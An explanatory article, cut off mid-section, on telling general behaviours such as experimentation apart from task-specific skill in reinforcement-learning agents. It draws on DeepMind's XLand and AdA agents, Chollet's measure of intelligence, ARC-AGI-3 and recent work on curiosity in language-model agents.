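# How to tell general behaviours such as experimentation from task-specific skill in reinforcement-learning agents

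## Reinforcement-learning agents and the 2021 claim of general behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated room or the surroundings of a real robot, and a number called the reward scores the results of its actions. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the agent so that actions that brought more reward become more likely, without anyone showing it the right moves.

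The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the process as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives the environment's current state and selects an action, then the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. Often the agent receives only part of the state. For example, a robot's camera shows only what is in front of it, so the robot needs memory to go back for something it passed a minute ago.

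Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines an agent as having an internal state $z_t$, its memory of what has happened up to step $t$. The agent chooses an action using its policy $\pi$, a rule that maps the internal state to an action, $a_t = \pi(z_t)$. The environment then returns an observation $o_{t+1}$, and the agent updates its internal state using the previous state, the action and the new observation, $z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$. The goal of training is to find the policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

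A task is an environment together with a rule for giving reward. A trial is one attempt at a task, from its starting state to its end. An episode is one or more trials at the same task during which the agent keeps its memory. Many papers use "episode" for a single attempt, so readers need to check which meaning a paper uses. Researchers train an agent on training tasks and set aside others, called held-out tasks, for testing.

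During a test the agent's weights normally stay fixed, but it can still find things out because its memory keeps changing. This is easy to confuse with training, but every reinforcement-learning agent is trained by a long process of trial and error, whether or not it experiments once finished. A finished agent experiments if, within a trial or an episode and with its weights fixed, it tries something, observes the outcome, and acts differently because of it.

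### Why skill at one game seldom carries over

DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the champion programs at chess, shogi and Go, but it trained separately on each game and had to repeat the whole process to learn another. *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (DeepMind, 2021) gives this limitation as the reason for the work it announced. The technical paper behind that announcement, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), describes the same pattern in other well-known game-playing agents. The map or the opponent could change between training and testing, but the goal stayed the same, and changing it could make the agent fail completely.

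This is because a network trained on a goal that never varies gets no extra reward for taking the goal into account, so training builds the demands of that one goal into the weights as fixed habits. Often the agent has no input that could specify a different goal. A further problem arises even when the goal stays the same, because any cue that happens to coincide with reward during training works as well as what actually matters.

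In Pong, a table-tennis video game, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Agents learned to use the paddle as that guide, though an observer might well think they were following the ball itself. The observer would discover the mistake only by altering or hiding the opponent, which makes the agents play worse.

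Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for the same weakness across many Atari games. They changed values in the games' working memory to produce variations, such as a road-crossing game in which the traffic stops. Most of the variations make the game easier, which is useful because a drop in score on a harder game might only show that the game is harder. On 15 games, with one variation each, people who had practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes did better on 13 of the variations and worse on two. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that play from raw pixels, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15.

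The title of that paper overstates its results. Over a wider set of variations, IMPALA still averaged above the expert human reference score, so "failure" here often means losing much of a very large lead over that score. These agents had also each trained on a single, unchanging game. The results show what that kind of training tends to produce, but they leave open what happens when an agent trains on a great many tasks and goals, which DeepMind had tried four years earlier.

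### XLand

DeepMind's team saw the problem as a shortage of data, where each data point is a whole task. Nobody could write enough games by hand, so the team built XLand, a system that generates them automatically.

An XLand world is a walled, rectangular 3D space with floors at different heights and ramps between them. It contains movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple and yellow, which roll and fall according to simulated physics. Up to three players, each with a first-person view, can walk, turn, pick things up and use a gadget. One kind of gadget freezes an object for five seconds. The other tags an object or a player, removing it for three seconds and then returning it to where it began. A task consists of a world, a goal for each player, and the policies that control the other players.

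Goals come from a small formal language with four relations: near, on, see and hold. Applying a relation to particular players, objects or floors gives a statement that is true or false at any given moment. *Near(me, yellow sphere)*, for instance, is true when the two are at most one metre apart, in a world where players stand 1.65 metres tall. There are 212 such statements, and a goal may also use the negation of any of them. AND joins statements into an option, and OR joins options into a goal. One example from the paper comes out like this:

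> *hold(me, purple sphere)* AND *near(me, yellow sphere)*
> OR
> *near(me, yellow sphere)* AND *see(me, opponent)* AND NOT *hold(opponent, yellow sphere)*

At each step the player receives a reward of 1 if at least one option is true in full, and 0 otherwise. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when statement $j$ of option $i$ holds in state $s$, and 0 when it does not, the rule is

$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s).$$

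The minimum is 1 only if every statement in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if this holds for at least one option. Suppose the agent is standing beside the yellow sphere, holding nothing, with the opponent behind it. Neither option is fully true, so the agent earns 0. It then turns round and sees the opponent, who is not holding the yellow sphere, and it earns 1 on every step for which this remains true. If the opponent then grabs the yellow sphere, the reward returns to 0.

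A trial runs for 900 steps, about two minutes at normal speed, so a player can collect at most 900. Reaching the goal early and keeping it true both raise the total.

At each step, an XLand agent receives a small colour image (72 by 96 pixels), readings about its own movement and whatever it is holding, its last action, and its goal. The announcement describes the goal as text, but the network received it as a coded table. The agent does not receive the other players' goals or the reward, which shaped the weights during training but was never an input to the policy. In most video games, an agent could in principle push buttons until the score goes up. An XLand agent has no score to watch, so it has to work out from the images whether its goal is met. If it tries one arrangement of objects after another and stops at the right one, it must therefore have some way of recognising that arrangement.

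Each agent of the final generation, according to DeepMind, played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 different worlds, which made 3.4 million distinct tasks, over 200 billion steps. At 900 steps to a trial this comes to some 220 million trials, or about 850 years of play at normal speed. (The training went through several stages, with different rewards in the early ones.)

These numbers are large, but they are a tiny fraction of the possible games and worlds. Stooke and colleagues calculate that goals with three options of three statements each, drawn from 200 statements, allow more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games, and that a world of 9 by 9 tiles has more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts. An agent that does well on a freshly generated game is therefore not replaying a solution to that exact game. But its success doesn't show that it has learned something general, because every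 game uses the same four relations, the same objects and the same physics. The designers also deliberately made the space smooth, so that a small change to a game gives a game with similar properties. A new XLand game can therefore be very much like thousands of earlier ones, even if that exact game has never occurred before.

### What DeepMind said it saw

DeepMind reported that its final agents earned some reward on every generated held-out task, except for a handful that were impossible even for people. Its explanation of this result drew attention. DeepMind wrote that the agents exhibited "general, heuristic behaviours such as experimentation", which it described as widely applicable and not specialised to one task. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often helps but may not be the best move in a particular case.

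The paper gives examples of general behaviours. The agent explores until it recognises that it has reached a rewarding state. It seeks out another player to see what that player is doing, whatever its own goal. It tags a player who is holding an object involved in the agent's goal, whatever that player intends. The paper also lists simple tool use, switching between the options of a goal, and cooperation.

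DeepMind made this claim more firmly in some places than in others. A caption in the announcement states without qualification that agents learn a generic behaviour of trial and error and stop when they recognise the correct state. In the paper, the case study that best fits this description, in which an agent shuffles three cubes about, leads only to the suggestion that the behaviour could be a general fallback for when the agent has no ready solution. The announcement also concedes that the agents' behaviour often looks accidental, though it happens consistently. The cautious versions seem closer to what the observations support. An agent that moves cubes around until they end up in the right place may be experimenting, or it may be moving them because doing so usually earned reward in training.

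### Why it matters which one is right

An agent in use will meet situations that its tests didn't cover. If it succeeds on the tests by trying things, checking the results and adjusting, there is reason to expect that approach to work in untested situations. But if it succeeds because its habits suit regularities in the tasks that the training program happened to generate, it will fail on tasks without them, and its test scores won't show which tasks those are.

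The XLand agents reached such a boundary in some hand-designed tasks, where a chasm separated the agent from an object it had to get near. To succeed, the agent had to build a ramp across, but the agents fell in and stayed there. No training world had contained a pit without an exit, and Stooke and colleagues took the failure as a sign that the agents acted as though they could not get trapped. Until then, a habit of dropping to lower ground would have looked like competent navigation.

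The distinction also matters for unwanted behaviour. An agent with a general tendency to try things until something works will do so even in situations where a wrong try does damage, including some where nobody thought to look for this behaviour. Someone who mistakes the general behaviour for a narrow skill will underestimate the range of situations in which it can appear.

XLand dates from 2021, and many current agents build on language models, but the question is still how to tell general behaviours from task-specific skill. High scores on unseen tasks are not enough to answer it. The following checks can go much further towards an answer, and their order matters because each relies on the results of the earlier ones.

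1. State which behaviour the claim is about, on which tasks it should appear, and what result would count against it.
2. Find out what the training rewarded. If the training paid for the behaviour directly, its appearance in a test is much less surprising.
3. Test the behaviour itself. For experimentation this means changing what the agent's actions reveal, and seeing whether its later choices change accordingly.
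4. Ask whether a large collection of narrow skills, each tied to its own kind of task, would have produced the same results.
5. For an agent built on a language model, go through all of these again with the model's earlier training in view, since a task can be missing from the reinforcement learning and still have turned up, solution included, in the text that the model learned from.

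## Stating the claim precisely enough to test

Calling an agent "general" can mean that it succeeds on many tasks, that it shows the same behaviour across many tasks, or that it learns new tasks quickly. People often assert all three at once and then treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

A hypothetical test set of 100 rooms shows how much they differ. Each room has a closed door and some way of opening it. Ten rooms have a keypad, and the rest have levers, floor plates, sliding blocks and so on. An agent gets several trials in each room and keeps its memory between trials.

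- The catalogue agent has 95 separate routines, one for each of 95 rooms. It recognises the room, plays the routine and opens the door. No pattern of action recurs from room to room, and in the five rooms it has no routine for, its tenth trial goes no better than its first.
- The pressing agent pushes and pulls whatever it can reach, in every room, and stops when the door opens. This opens 30 doors, against five for an agent that moves at random, so the habit clearly helps. But the agent fails in most rooms, and it starts each trial as if it had never seen the room before.
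- The keypad agent works out any new code within three trials, because the keypads light up when a digit is right. In the 90 rooms without a keypad it stands still.

The keypad agent learns new tasks quickly, but it opens only ten doors and uses its method in only ten rooms. The agent would have counted as general in all three senses if the test set had contained only keypad rooms.

Stooke and colleagues make a version of each claim about their XLand agents. The agents earned reward across the held-out tasks (many tasks), and they explored and tagged in similar ways whatever the goal (one behaviour). The claim about fast learning rests on further training. Another 100 million steps on a single new task could raise an agent's score drastically, whereas a new network trained on that task often failed completely. This training took about 30 minutes of computing, but at 900 steps per trial it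 amounts to some 110,000 trials, or five months of play at normal speed. It also changed the agent's weights, while the keypad agent needed three trials and changed only its memory. Researchers call what the keypad agent did few-shot adaptation, and they call success on a held-out task at the first trial zero-shot generalisation.

### General, heuristic, emergent

An agent is general only over some range of tasks, so a claim that it is general has no definite meaning unless it specifies the range. The range includes how often each kind of task occurs, because the keypad agent's score depends entirely on the share of tasks that involve keypads.

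The same gap causes trouble in the wider argument over artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on a profile of mental abilities or on efficiency of learning. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so these verdicts are provisional. The claim does still seem underspecified, because "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets.

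A range can also be smaller than it looks if its tasks are near copies of one another. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes a practical check for this in *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, and the foundation wanted every game to be new. Its developers asked whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. For example, if the separate solutions had 200 lines each, a joint program would meet this threshold with 200 lines or fewer. Many of XLand's games would probably fail this check, since they could all use the same code for walking, looking and holding.

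A heuristic is only a rule of thumb, so an agent that follows one should follow it even where it does harm. For example, the XLand agents tend to tag anyone who holds an object they need, which is a mistake if that player was about to bring it to them. Seeing an agent make this mistake is better evidence of a heuristic than seeing it succeed. For the same reason, losing to a specialist on one task does not count against the claim.

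"Emergent" is the least useful of these words, because it has at least three meanings.

It can mean unrewarded, in the sense that no part of the reward is specifically for the behaviour. XLand rewards agents for satisfying goals and gives no separate reward for experimenting. But experimenting that leads to a satisfied goal is rewarded indirectly, so training will strengthen it.

"Emergent" can mean unplanned, but this sense fits XLand badly because Stooke and colleagues say they designed the environment "to promote the emergence of general behaviour". They may not have planned the particular behaviours, but they hoped for general ones.

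"Emergent" can mean unrewarded or unexpected. The second meaning describes the observers more than the agent, because a behaviour that surprised people in 2021 may surprise nobody now, though the agent is the same. A tester can check only the first meaning against the training setup, so a claim should be worded as "no reward term refers to this behaviour" instead of using "emergent".

### Skill, and the efficiency of acquiring it

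The best-known attempt to separate being good at tasks from being good at learning them is François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated range of tasks. Skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because designers can raise it by building in knowledge of the task, which Chollet calls priors, or by supplying more training data, which he calls experience. With enough of either, a system can reach almost any level of skill and still fail in new situations.

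Without the weights and averages of the full formula, each task contributes to the measure according to a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is roughly the share of the test's requirements that goes beyond those of the training situations. The catalogue agent does badly on this measure because its routines are priors or experience, depending on how it got them, and the rooms it opens require nothing beyond them.

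ARC-AGI-3 applies this idea by counting actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, scores a system by the number of actions it needs to solve an unfamiliar game, compared with the number people need. Trying everything blindly uses more actions and lowers the score, while reasoning inside the system before a move does not count as an action.

This makes it easy to compare people with machines, but the count leaves out priors and everything the system experienced before the test. A system that had practised on very similar games would look efficient. So the measure depends on the games being new, which the foundation found hard to ensure with its older puzzles. It believes that leading models have trained, deliberately or not, on enormous numbers of puzzles like the ones in its earlier tests. As one piece of evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour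 code, in which 3 stands for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that efficiency is not a single number, because learning curves cross. If one student learns quickly up to 90% and then slows down, while another starts slowly but learns faster beyond 90%, it is unclear which is more intelligent. Chen thinks the definition only works if learners improve at a constant rate, which they don't.

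Chollet's formula can handle this objection because it measures efficiency at a stated level of skill. Suppose the quick starter reaches 90% after 10 trials and 95% after 100, while the slow starter reaches 90% after 30 and 95% after 40. The quick starter is the more efficient learner at 90%, and the slow starter is at 95%. Neither is more efficient overall, but the definition doesn't require a constant learning rate. (Chen also describes Chollet as assuming unlimited data. Chollet's view is nearly the opposite, since unlimited data is one way to reach high skill without learning efficiently.) The objection does show that anyone who says an agent "learns fast" has to name the level it reaches.

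All this may or may not amount to a definition of intelligence, but a claim about an agent's behaviour doesn't require one. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence reduces entirely to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of it, which is enough for such a claim.

### Four grades of experimentation

Efficiency measures how quickly an agent learns, not what it does in order to learn. An agent may learn fast because the environment reveals everything it needs, as the keypads do when they light up. "Experimentation" is a claim about what the agent does to learn, and people use the word for at least four things, from weak to strong. A room whose door depends on some switches can illustrate them.

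1. Undirected variation. The agent flips switches at random, and would go on flipping them the same way however much it had already seen.
2. Trial and error that stops at success. The agent flips one switch after another, watches the door and stops when it opens. It has to recognise success, but the order of its attempts may owe nothing to what it has found out, and it may try the same useless switch twice.
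3. Actions chosen for information. The agent flips a switch because the result will tell it something it can use later, even if this delays getting through the door.
4. Tests of rival hypotheses. The agent has two or more accounts of how the door works, picks an action on which they disagree, and drops the account that turns out wrong.

Suppose the door opens either when the red switch is up or when any two switches are up, and the agent considers these rules equally likely. Raising red and blue together opens the door under both rules, so it is the surest way through, and it teaches the agent nothing. Raising red alone opens the door under only one of the rules, so the result settles the question. The usual measure of this is expected information gain,

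$$G(a) = H(b) - \mathbb{E}_o\big[H(b \mid a, o)\big],$$

where $H(b)$ is the uncertainty in the agent's beliefs $b$, measured in bits, and the second term is the uncertainty it expects to have left after taking action $a$ and seeing outcome $o$. Raising both switches gains 0 bits and raising red alone gains 1 bit.

An agent that will only ever meet this one door should raise both switches. Raising red alone makes sense if many more doors follow the same rule and switches are slow to move. So an agent that passes up information may still be able to seek it, and a fair test has to make the information worth having.

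The XLand agents explore until they recognise a rewarding state, which is trial and error that stops at success. Stooke and colleagues also call this exploration "directed", a term that suggests something stronger but leaves open what directs it. An agent that heads for the objects named in its goal is directed in one sense, even if it never acts in order to find something out. The agent that shuffled three cubes could simply have been heading for the objects in its goal. Experimentation in the strict sense requires actions chosen for the information they provide. Trial and error is commonly called experimentation too, which does little harm as long as whoever makes the claim states that they mean trial and error.

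### The five commitments

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper about agents built on language models, is the most detailed recent attempt to define the stronger grades precisely. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text, called its context, and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. An agent built on one issues commands as text and reads the results, which are added to the context.

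Amayuelas and colleagues argue that these agents "do not explore curiously, they explore stochastically" (by chance variation). Once training ends, the weights $\theta$ and the function $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ from context to next word are fixed. Engineers can make the choice of words more random, generate many answers and keep the best, search through a tree of partial answers, or fetch documents for the model to read. These methods change how they sample from the function or what goes into it, but not the function itself.

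They call this interaction-level exploration, in which actions and contexts vary while the predictive function stays fixed. They contrast it with model-level adaptation, in which the system revises its own means of prediction so that its predictions about the environment improve as it operates. They consider interaction-level exploration necessary but not sufficient for curiosity.

The standard comes from older work in reinforcement learning, where designers gave agents an extra reward for finding things out. Early versions rewarded surprise, meaning a large error in the agent's predictions. This led to the noisy TV problem, in which an agent never leaves a screen of random static because its predictions stay wrong and it keeps earning the reward. Later versions instead rewarded a fall in the error, which doesn't happen with random static.

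The paper derives five commitments from this tradition and suggests tests for the first four. The commitments apply to the whole system around the language model, including whatever stores its predictions and its long-term memory.

1. Predict the environment. The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, which is different from being unsure what it will itself write next. To test this, ask for a prediction before each action and score it against the result.
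2. Update from interaction. The predictions improve during the episode because of what the agent has just observed, and not because it already knew the answer or looked it up. Its errors on responses it hasn't yet seen should fall further than those of a control agent that did not get the observations.
3. Act to learn. The agent chooses actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions. Given two actions of similar value for the task, it should prefer the more informative one, and the preference should vanish when the tester removes the internal signal that rewards learning.
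4. Retain the improvement. What the agent learned outlasts the context in which it learned it. Predictions should stay accurate after a reset that clears the context but keeps the long-term memory, and get worse if the reset clears both.
5. Choose what to investigate. The agent decides for itself what is worth predicting. This applies only to open-ended work, and an agent that meets the first four within a problem set by people still counts as curious.

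The paper's example is an agent investigating a new material. A stochastic explorer generates various hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. It has no estimate of which experiment would reduce its uncertainty most. A curious explorer works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, runs the most informative experiment, and uses the result to revise its hypotheses and plan the next one. Both try many things and may keep records. On the four grades, the stochastic explorer is at best doing trial and error, while the curious one is testing rival hypotheses.

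Amayuelas and colleagues then apply the commitments to existing systems. Methods that reward a model for varied output fail the first, because variety in the output carries no information about the world. Voyager, an agent that builds a library of reusable programs, stores what it learns but doesn't choose actions for the information they would reveal. WorldLLM meets all four task-driven commitments by keeping a list of hypotheses in plain language and revising it as results come in.

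WorldLLM does this without changing its weights, so fixed weights alone cannot disqualify the other agents, although much of the paper's argument starts from them. The criterion is whether some part of the system makes predictions, learns from results and steers the choice of actions.

### Can memory count as a model?

The strongest of the three opposing views that Amayuelas and colleagues discuss is that the agent is already updating a model, which is in its context. An agent's predictions often improve as its context fills with observations, and some researchers interpret this as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the agent narrows down which pattern from its training applies.

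The paper accepts that in-context learning may well satisfy the first two commitments. By itself, it does not satisfy the third, because better predictions need not affect which action the agent chooses. It also does not satisfy the fourth, because anything stored only in the context disappears with the context. The paper adds that different prompts or different sampling cannot solve either problem.

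Part of the disagreement is about what "the model" means. The agent's prediction can be written as $F(c_t, a)$, where $c_t$ is its context at step $t$ and $a$ is an action it might take. $F$ never changes, but the rule the agent applies to actions at step $t$, $f_t(a) = F(c_t, a)$, changes with every observation. Whether the model updates therefore depends on whether "the model" means $F$ or $f_t$. The same is true of any network with fixed weights and a changing memory, including XLand's agents. No experiment can settle this part of the disagreement, because both sides expect the same behaviour.

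The third commitment does predict something about behaviour, namely whether the agent goes out of its way for information. An agent with fixed weights could in principle do this, if training produced a policy that picks informative actions and keeps the results in its context. The paper cites an attempt to train a policy to seek whatever most improves a frozen in-context learner, but it worked only when the actions left the environment unchanged. The fourth commitment matters for long projects, but a claim about what an agent does within one episode can leave it out.

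The other two opposing views are weaker. One is that agents with tools already interact with an environment. The paper answers that interacting isn't the same as learning from the results, and cites measurements in which agents came across useful information but failed to act on it. The other is that reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights. It does, but normally before deployment, so the changes cannot reflect what the agent saw a minute ago. The paper grants that meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy over many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one, comes closer.

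### Behaviour or computation

Amayuelas and colleagues call their category "computational, not behavioral", meaning that whether a system is curious depends on how it works inside. They judge a system by its design when they can inspect its parts. When the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, they recommend behavioural tests. Until someone has run those tests, they conclude only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", not that it is absent.

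How an agent works internally matters, because a large enough catalogue of routines could pass any fixed set of behavioural tests and then fail in a new setting. But a design doesn't show that its parts work, since a component labelled "predictor" may make useless predictions. A single network trained on reward, like XLand's, has no labelled parts to inspect. The suggested test of the third commitment requires switching off a signal that rewards learning, but such a network may have no separate signal of that kind. It may seek information only because information led to reward in training.

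For most purposes, it is better to define experimentation by behaviour and treat the agent's computation as a possible explanation of that behaviour. A behavioural claim applies to any agent, and an outsider can show it to be false. A further claim about the computation needs its own evidence.

"The agent shows emergent, general experimentation" fails on every count so far. For an agent in the invented rooms, a claim that someone could test might read:

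> With its weights fixed, the agent chooses between two actions that are equally likely to open the door. In at least 70% of these choices, it takes the action that would reveal more about how the door works, and its later actions fit what it saw. This holds separately for doors worked by switches, floor plates and sliding blocks, under rules that did not occur in training. In matched rooms where neither action reveals anything, it takes each of the same two actions close to half the time.

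The behaviour here is choosing actions to gain information, so doors opened by trial and error do not support the claim. The claim covers three kinds of door, but not keypads or rooms with other players. The comparison is with the same agent in rooms where there is nothing to learn, in case it simply prefers red switches. The 70% figure is arbitrary, but someone has to choose a figure before the test, because almost any result can look like support afterwards.

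Any of these results would refute the claim, even if the agent opened every door: a preference below 70% for any of the three kinds of door, an equally strong preference in the matched rooms, or later actions that stay the same when the tester changes what the agent sees.

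## Checking what the training rewarded

Task reward can strengthen experimentation even when no part of the reward is specifically for experimenting. Checking the training therefore means looking for any reward aimed at experimentation, or at something close to it, and working out whether task reward alone would have favoured experimentation on the training tasks.

### Two levers

An agent pulls one of two levers in each trial. The known lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown lever gives the same reward on every pull, which is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The agent can find out which only by pulling it.

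With one trial per episode, pulling the unknown lever earns 0.4 on average and pulling the known lever earns 0.5. So training for reward produces an agent that doesn't pull the unknown lever.

With two trials and a memory that lasts through both, the agent can pull the unknown lever first, stay with it if it pays, and switch to the known lever if it doesn't. On average this earns

$$0.4 \times (1 + 1) + 0.6 \times (0 + 0.5) = 1.1,$$

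against 1.0 for pulling the known lever twice. Training now produces an agent that explores, although the payments are the same as before and none of them is for finding things out.

An agent that forgets the first result cannot act on it, so each pull of the unknown lever is again worth only 0.4, and exploring earns less than staying with the known lever.

Exploring can be the worse choice even for an agent with memory, because training algorithms usually give later reward less weight. If reward in the second trial counts $g$ times as much as reward in the first, exploring is worth $0.4(1+g) + 0.6 \times 0.5g$, or $0.4 + 0.7g$. The known lever is worth $0.5 + 0.5g$, so exploring is better only when $g$ exceeds 0.5. A training setup that treats every trial as a separate problem effectively sets $g$ to 0, so it does not reward agents for exploring to benefit the next trial.

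Whether training rewards exploration also depends on the probability $q$ that the unknown lever gives a reward. Over two undiscounted trials, exploring earns $2q + 0.5(1-q)$ on average, which beats 1.0 only when $q$ is above one third. If the unknown lever had given a reward in 30% of the training tasks instead of 40%, the same training would have produced an agent that never pulls it.

So there are four things to find out about an agent's training: how many tries it had at the same task, whether it remembered the earlier ones, whether later reward counted towards earlier actions, and how often an untried option turned out to be worth trying. The same reasoning applies within a single long trial, where an agent can search early and collect reward later.

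### AdA, an agent trained to learn within an episode

Meta-reinforcement learning deliberately creates these conditions by giving the agent several trials at each of many tasks and letting it keep its memory between those trials. DeepMind used this method, by then several years old, to train AdA (Adaptive Agent) on a vast range of tasks, as Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) describe in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*.

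AdA trained in an extended version of XLand whose worlds contain production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of objects. When the condition is met, the objects in it vanish and the listed objects appear. The program can hide a whole rule from the agent, or only one of the objects or relations in it.

In a hand-designed task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube, but the room doesn't contain one. One hidden rule creates the cube when the right objects meet. Another destroys objects the agent needs. In the first trial, the agent can't know which combination is right. A wrong guess ruins that trial, but the room resets before the next one and the agent keeps its memory.

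AdA trained on episodes of one to six trials, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Discounting continued across trial boundaries, so reward in a later trial counted towards the return for actions in an earlier one. AdA also received its latest reward as an input, which the original XLand agents never did, and it received the number of trials remaining. In the two-lever example, exploring earns an average of 3.9 over six undiscounted trials, while staying with the known lever earns 3.0.

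The agent was rewarded only for satisfying the goal. But the designers put dead-end rules, which use up objects and produce only useless ones, in many of the training tasks. Bauer and colleagues say that these put pressure on the agent not to trigger every rule indiscriminately. The training therefore favoured experimenting with some care, without a reward term for either experimentation or care.

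Most randomly generated tasks were too easy or too hard to teach AdA anything, so a curriculum chose among them. One method, no-op filtering, compared AdA's score on a new task with that of a policy that does nothing, and kept the task only if the two scores met certain conditions. The other, prioritised level replay, kept an archive of tasks with high estimated regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what it could have earned. It judged each task by the last trial alone, so a task stayed in the archive if its estimated regret was still high after AdA had had the earlier trials to learn in. This was another way the setup selected for learning within an episode.

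### What the ablations add

AdA's scores rose over repeated trials on most held-out tasks. Several ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to find out what it contributes, offer evidence about why. Bauer and colleagues ran each setting only once, because they had seen little variation between runs, and they report most of the comparisons as curves.

One study compared three memory designs in networks of matched size. A plain recurrent network, which compresses everything it has seen into one running summary, did not adapt. Adding attention, which lets the network look up stored records of earlier moments, gave it most of the performance of the best design, a Transformer, which uses attention throughout. The plain network had a memory too, so memory alone isn't enough. The agent must also be able to retrieve the relevant result from it.

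Another comparison is closer to the lever example. Agents that had trained on at most six trials per episode stopped improving after about 13 trials. When the maximum in training was raised to 24, scores in late trials rose significantly, even with the same memory, and rose more when the memory was also lengthened. Lengthening the memory without adding training trials brought no improvement, so the extra memory helped only when training rewarded its use.

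Both curricula did far better than choosing tasks uniformly at random, on the first trial and on later ones. Prioritised level replay beat no-op filtering, particularly when the agent had many trials. This may be because prioritised level replay selects tasks by what happens in the last trial, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

Bauer and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks. The small pool had 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, and the large pool had 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Agents of the same size scored higher on held-out tasks after training on the large pool, especially on the tasks they found hardest, and the larger network improved more. The team takes this as a sign that large networks tend to overfit the small pool, learning things that hold only for the tasks in it.

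If that is right, an agent that also learned from trial to trial could still learn task-specific skills, even when trained on 200 million tasks. The number of worlds and the number of games increased together, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference. The held-out tasks also came from the same generator as the training tasks, so a larger pool may simply be a denser sample of what that generator can produce.

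### How much exploration training for reward produces

The lever example suggests that training will settle on whatever amount of exploration earns the most reward over the training tasks. A theoretical argument supports this. An agent is Bayes-optimal if it starts with the correct odds for the tasks it will meet, updates them correctly after each observation, and chooses its actions to maximise its expected total reward. In two-trial episodes with the two levers, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the unknown lever first. Meta-reinforcement learning samples tasks at random and raises the average reward over them, which is an estimate of the expected total reward that a Bayes-optimal agent maximises.

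*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether trained networks learn the best possible policy, using tasks simple enough for that policy to be calculated. Ten were prediction tasks and four were two-armed bandits, which are like the two levers except that both payoffs are unknown and each pull may give a different amount. Each bandit episode lasted 20 steps and had newly drawn payoffs. The team trained ten small recurrent networks on each task and found their behaviour "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimum.

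The team also compared the internal states of the two kinds of agent. When a lever either pays or doesn't, an optimal agent needs to remember only how often each lever has paid and how often it has failed. The team trained a separate network to translate these counts into the trained agent's memory state, and another to translate the memory state into counts. When tested, the translated states largely led to the right outputs.

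The match between memory states is weaker evidence, because untrained networks often matched about as well. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that even a random recurrent network preserves much of its input, so a translator can recover the counts from the network's memory. The matching outputs are more informative, because a network has to use the counts correctly to produce them.

These results support the account of why exploration appears, but they don't show that AdA is Bayes-optimal. Nobody can calculate the best policy for its tasks, and AdA was still improving when its training ended after about five weeks.

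Bayes-optimal exploration also isn't necessarily general. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in a new situation as if it knew the uncertainty it faced. If an agent trained on the two levers enters a building where the unknown lever pays in only 10% of rooms, it will still pull that lever first in each room. It will average 0.65 over two trials, while pulling the known lever both times would have brought 1.0.

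This agent does experiment, since its second pull depends on the result of its first. But how readily it experiments comes from the odds in training, and it cannot tell from a single room that those odds have changed. Evidence that an agent experiments therefore doesn't show that it experiments sensibly outside the range of its training tasks.

### Was XLand's experimentation "emergent"?

The original XLand agents of 2021 did not get repeated trials at the same task. But their trials were long, so an agent that spent 300 of the 900 steps searching could still collect reward for the other 600. Ordinary reward could have favoured exploration within a trial, but it was not the only reward these agents or their predecessors received.

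DeepMind trained five generations of agents in sequence. For the first two it used an objective called self reward-play, which Stooke and colleagues introduce as one that encourages exploration. If $r_t$ is the ordinary reward at step $t$, always 0 or 1, the agent instead received

$$r_t^{\text{srp}} = |r_t - r_{t-1}|.$$

The self reward-play reward is 1 whenever the goal changes from unsatisfied to satisfied or back, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the goal is to be near the yellow sphere, an agent that walks up to the sphere and stands there for 100 steps earns about 100 under ordinary reward. Under self reward-play, it earns 1 for arriving, nothing for standing there, 1 for walking away and 1 for returning. The training also cut off the discounted sum of rewards at each change, so the agent gained most by causing the next change as quickly as possible.

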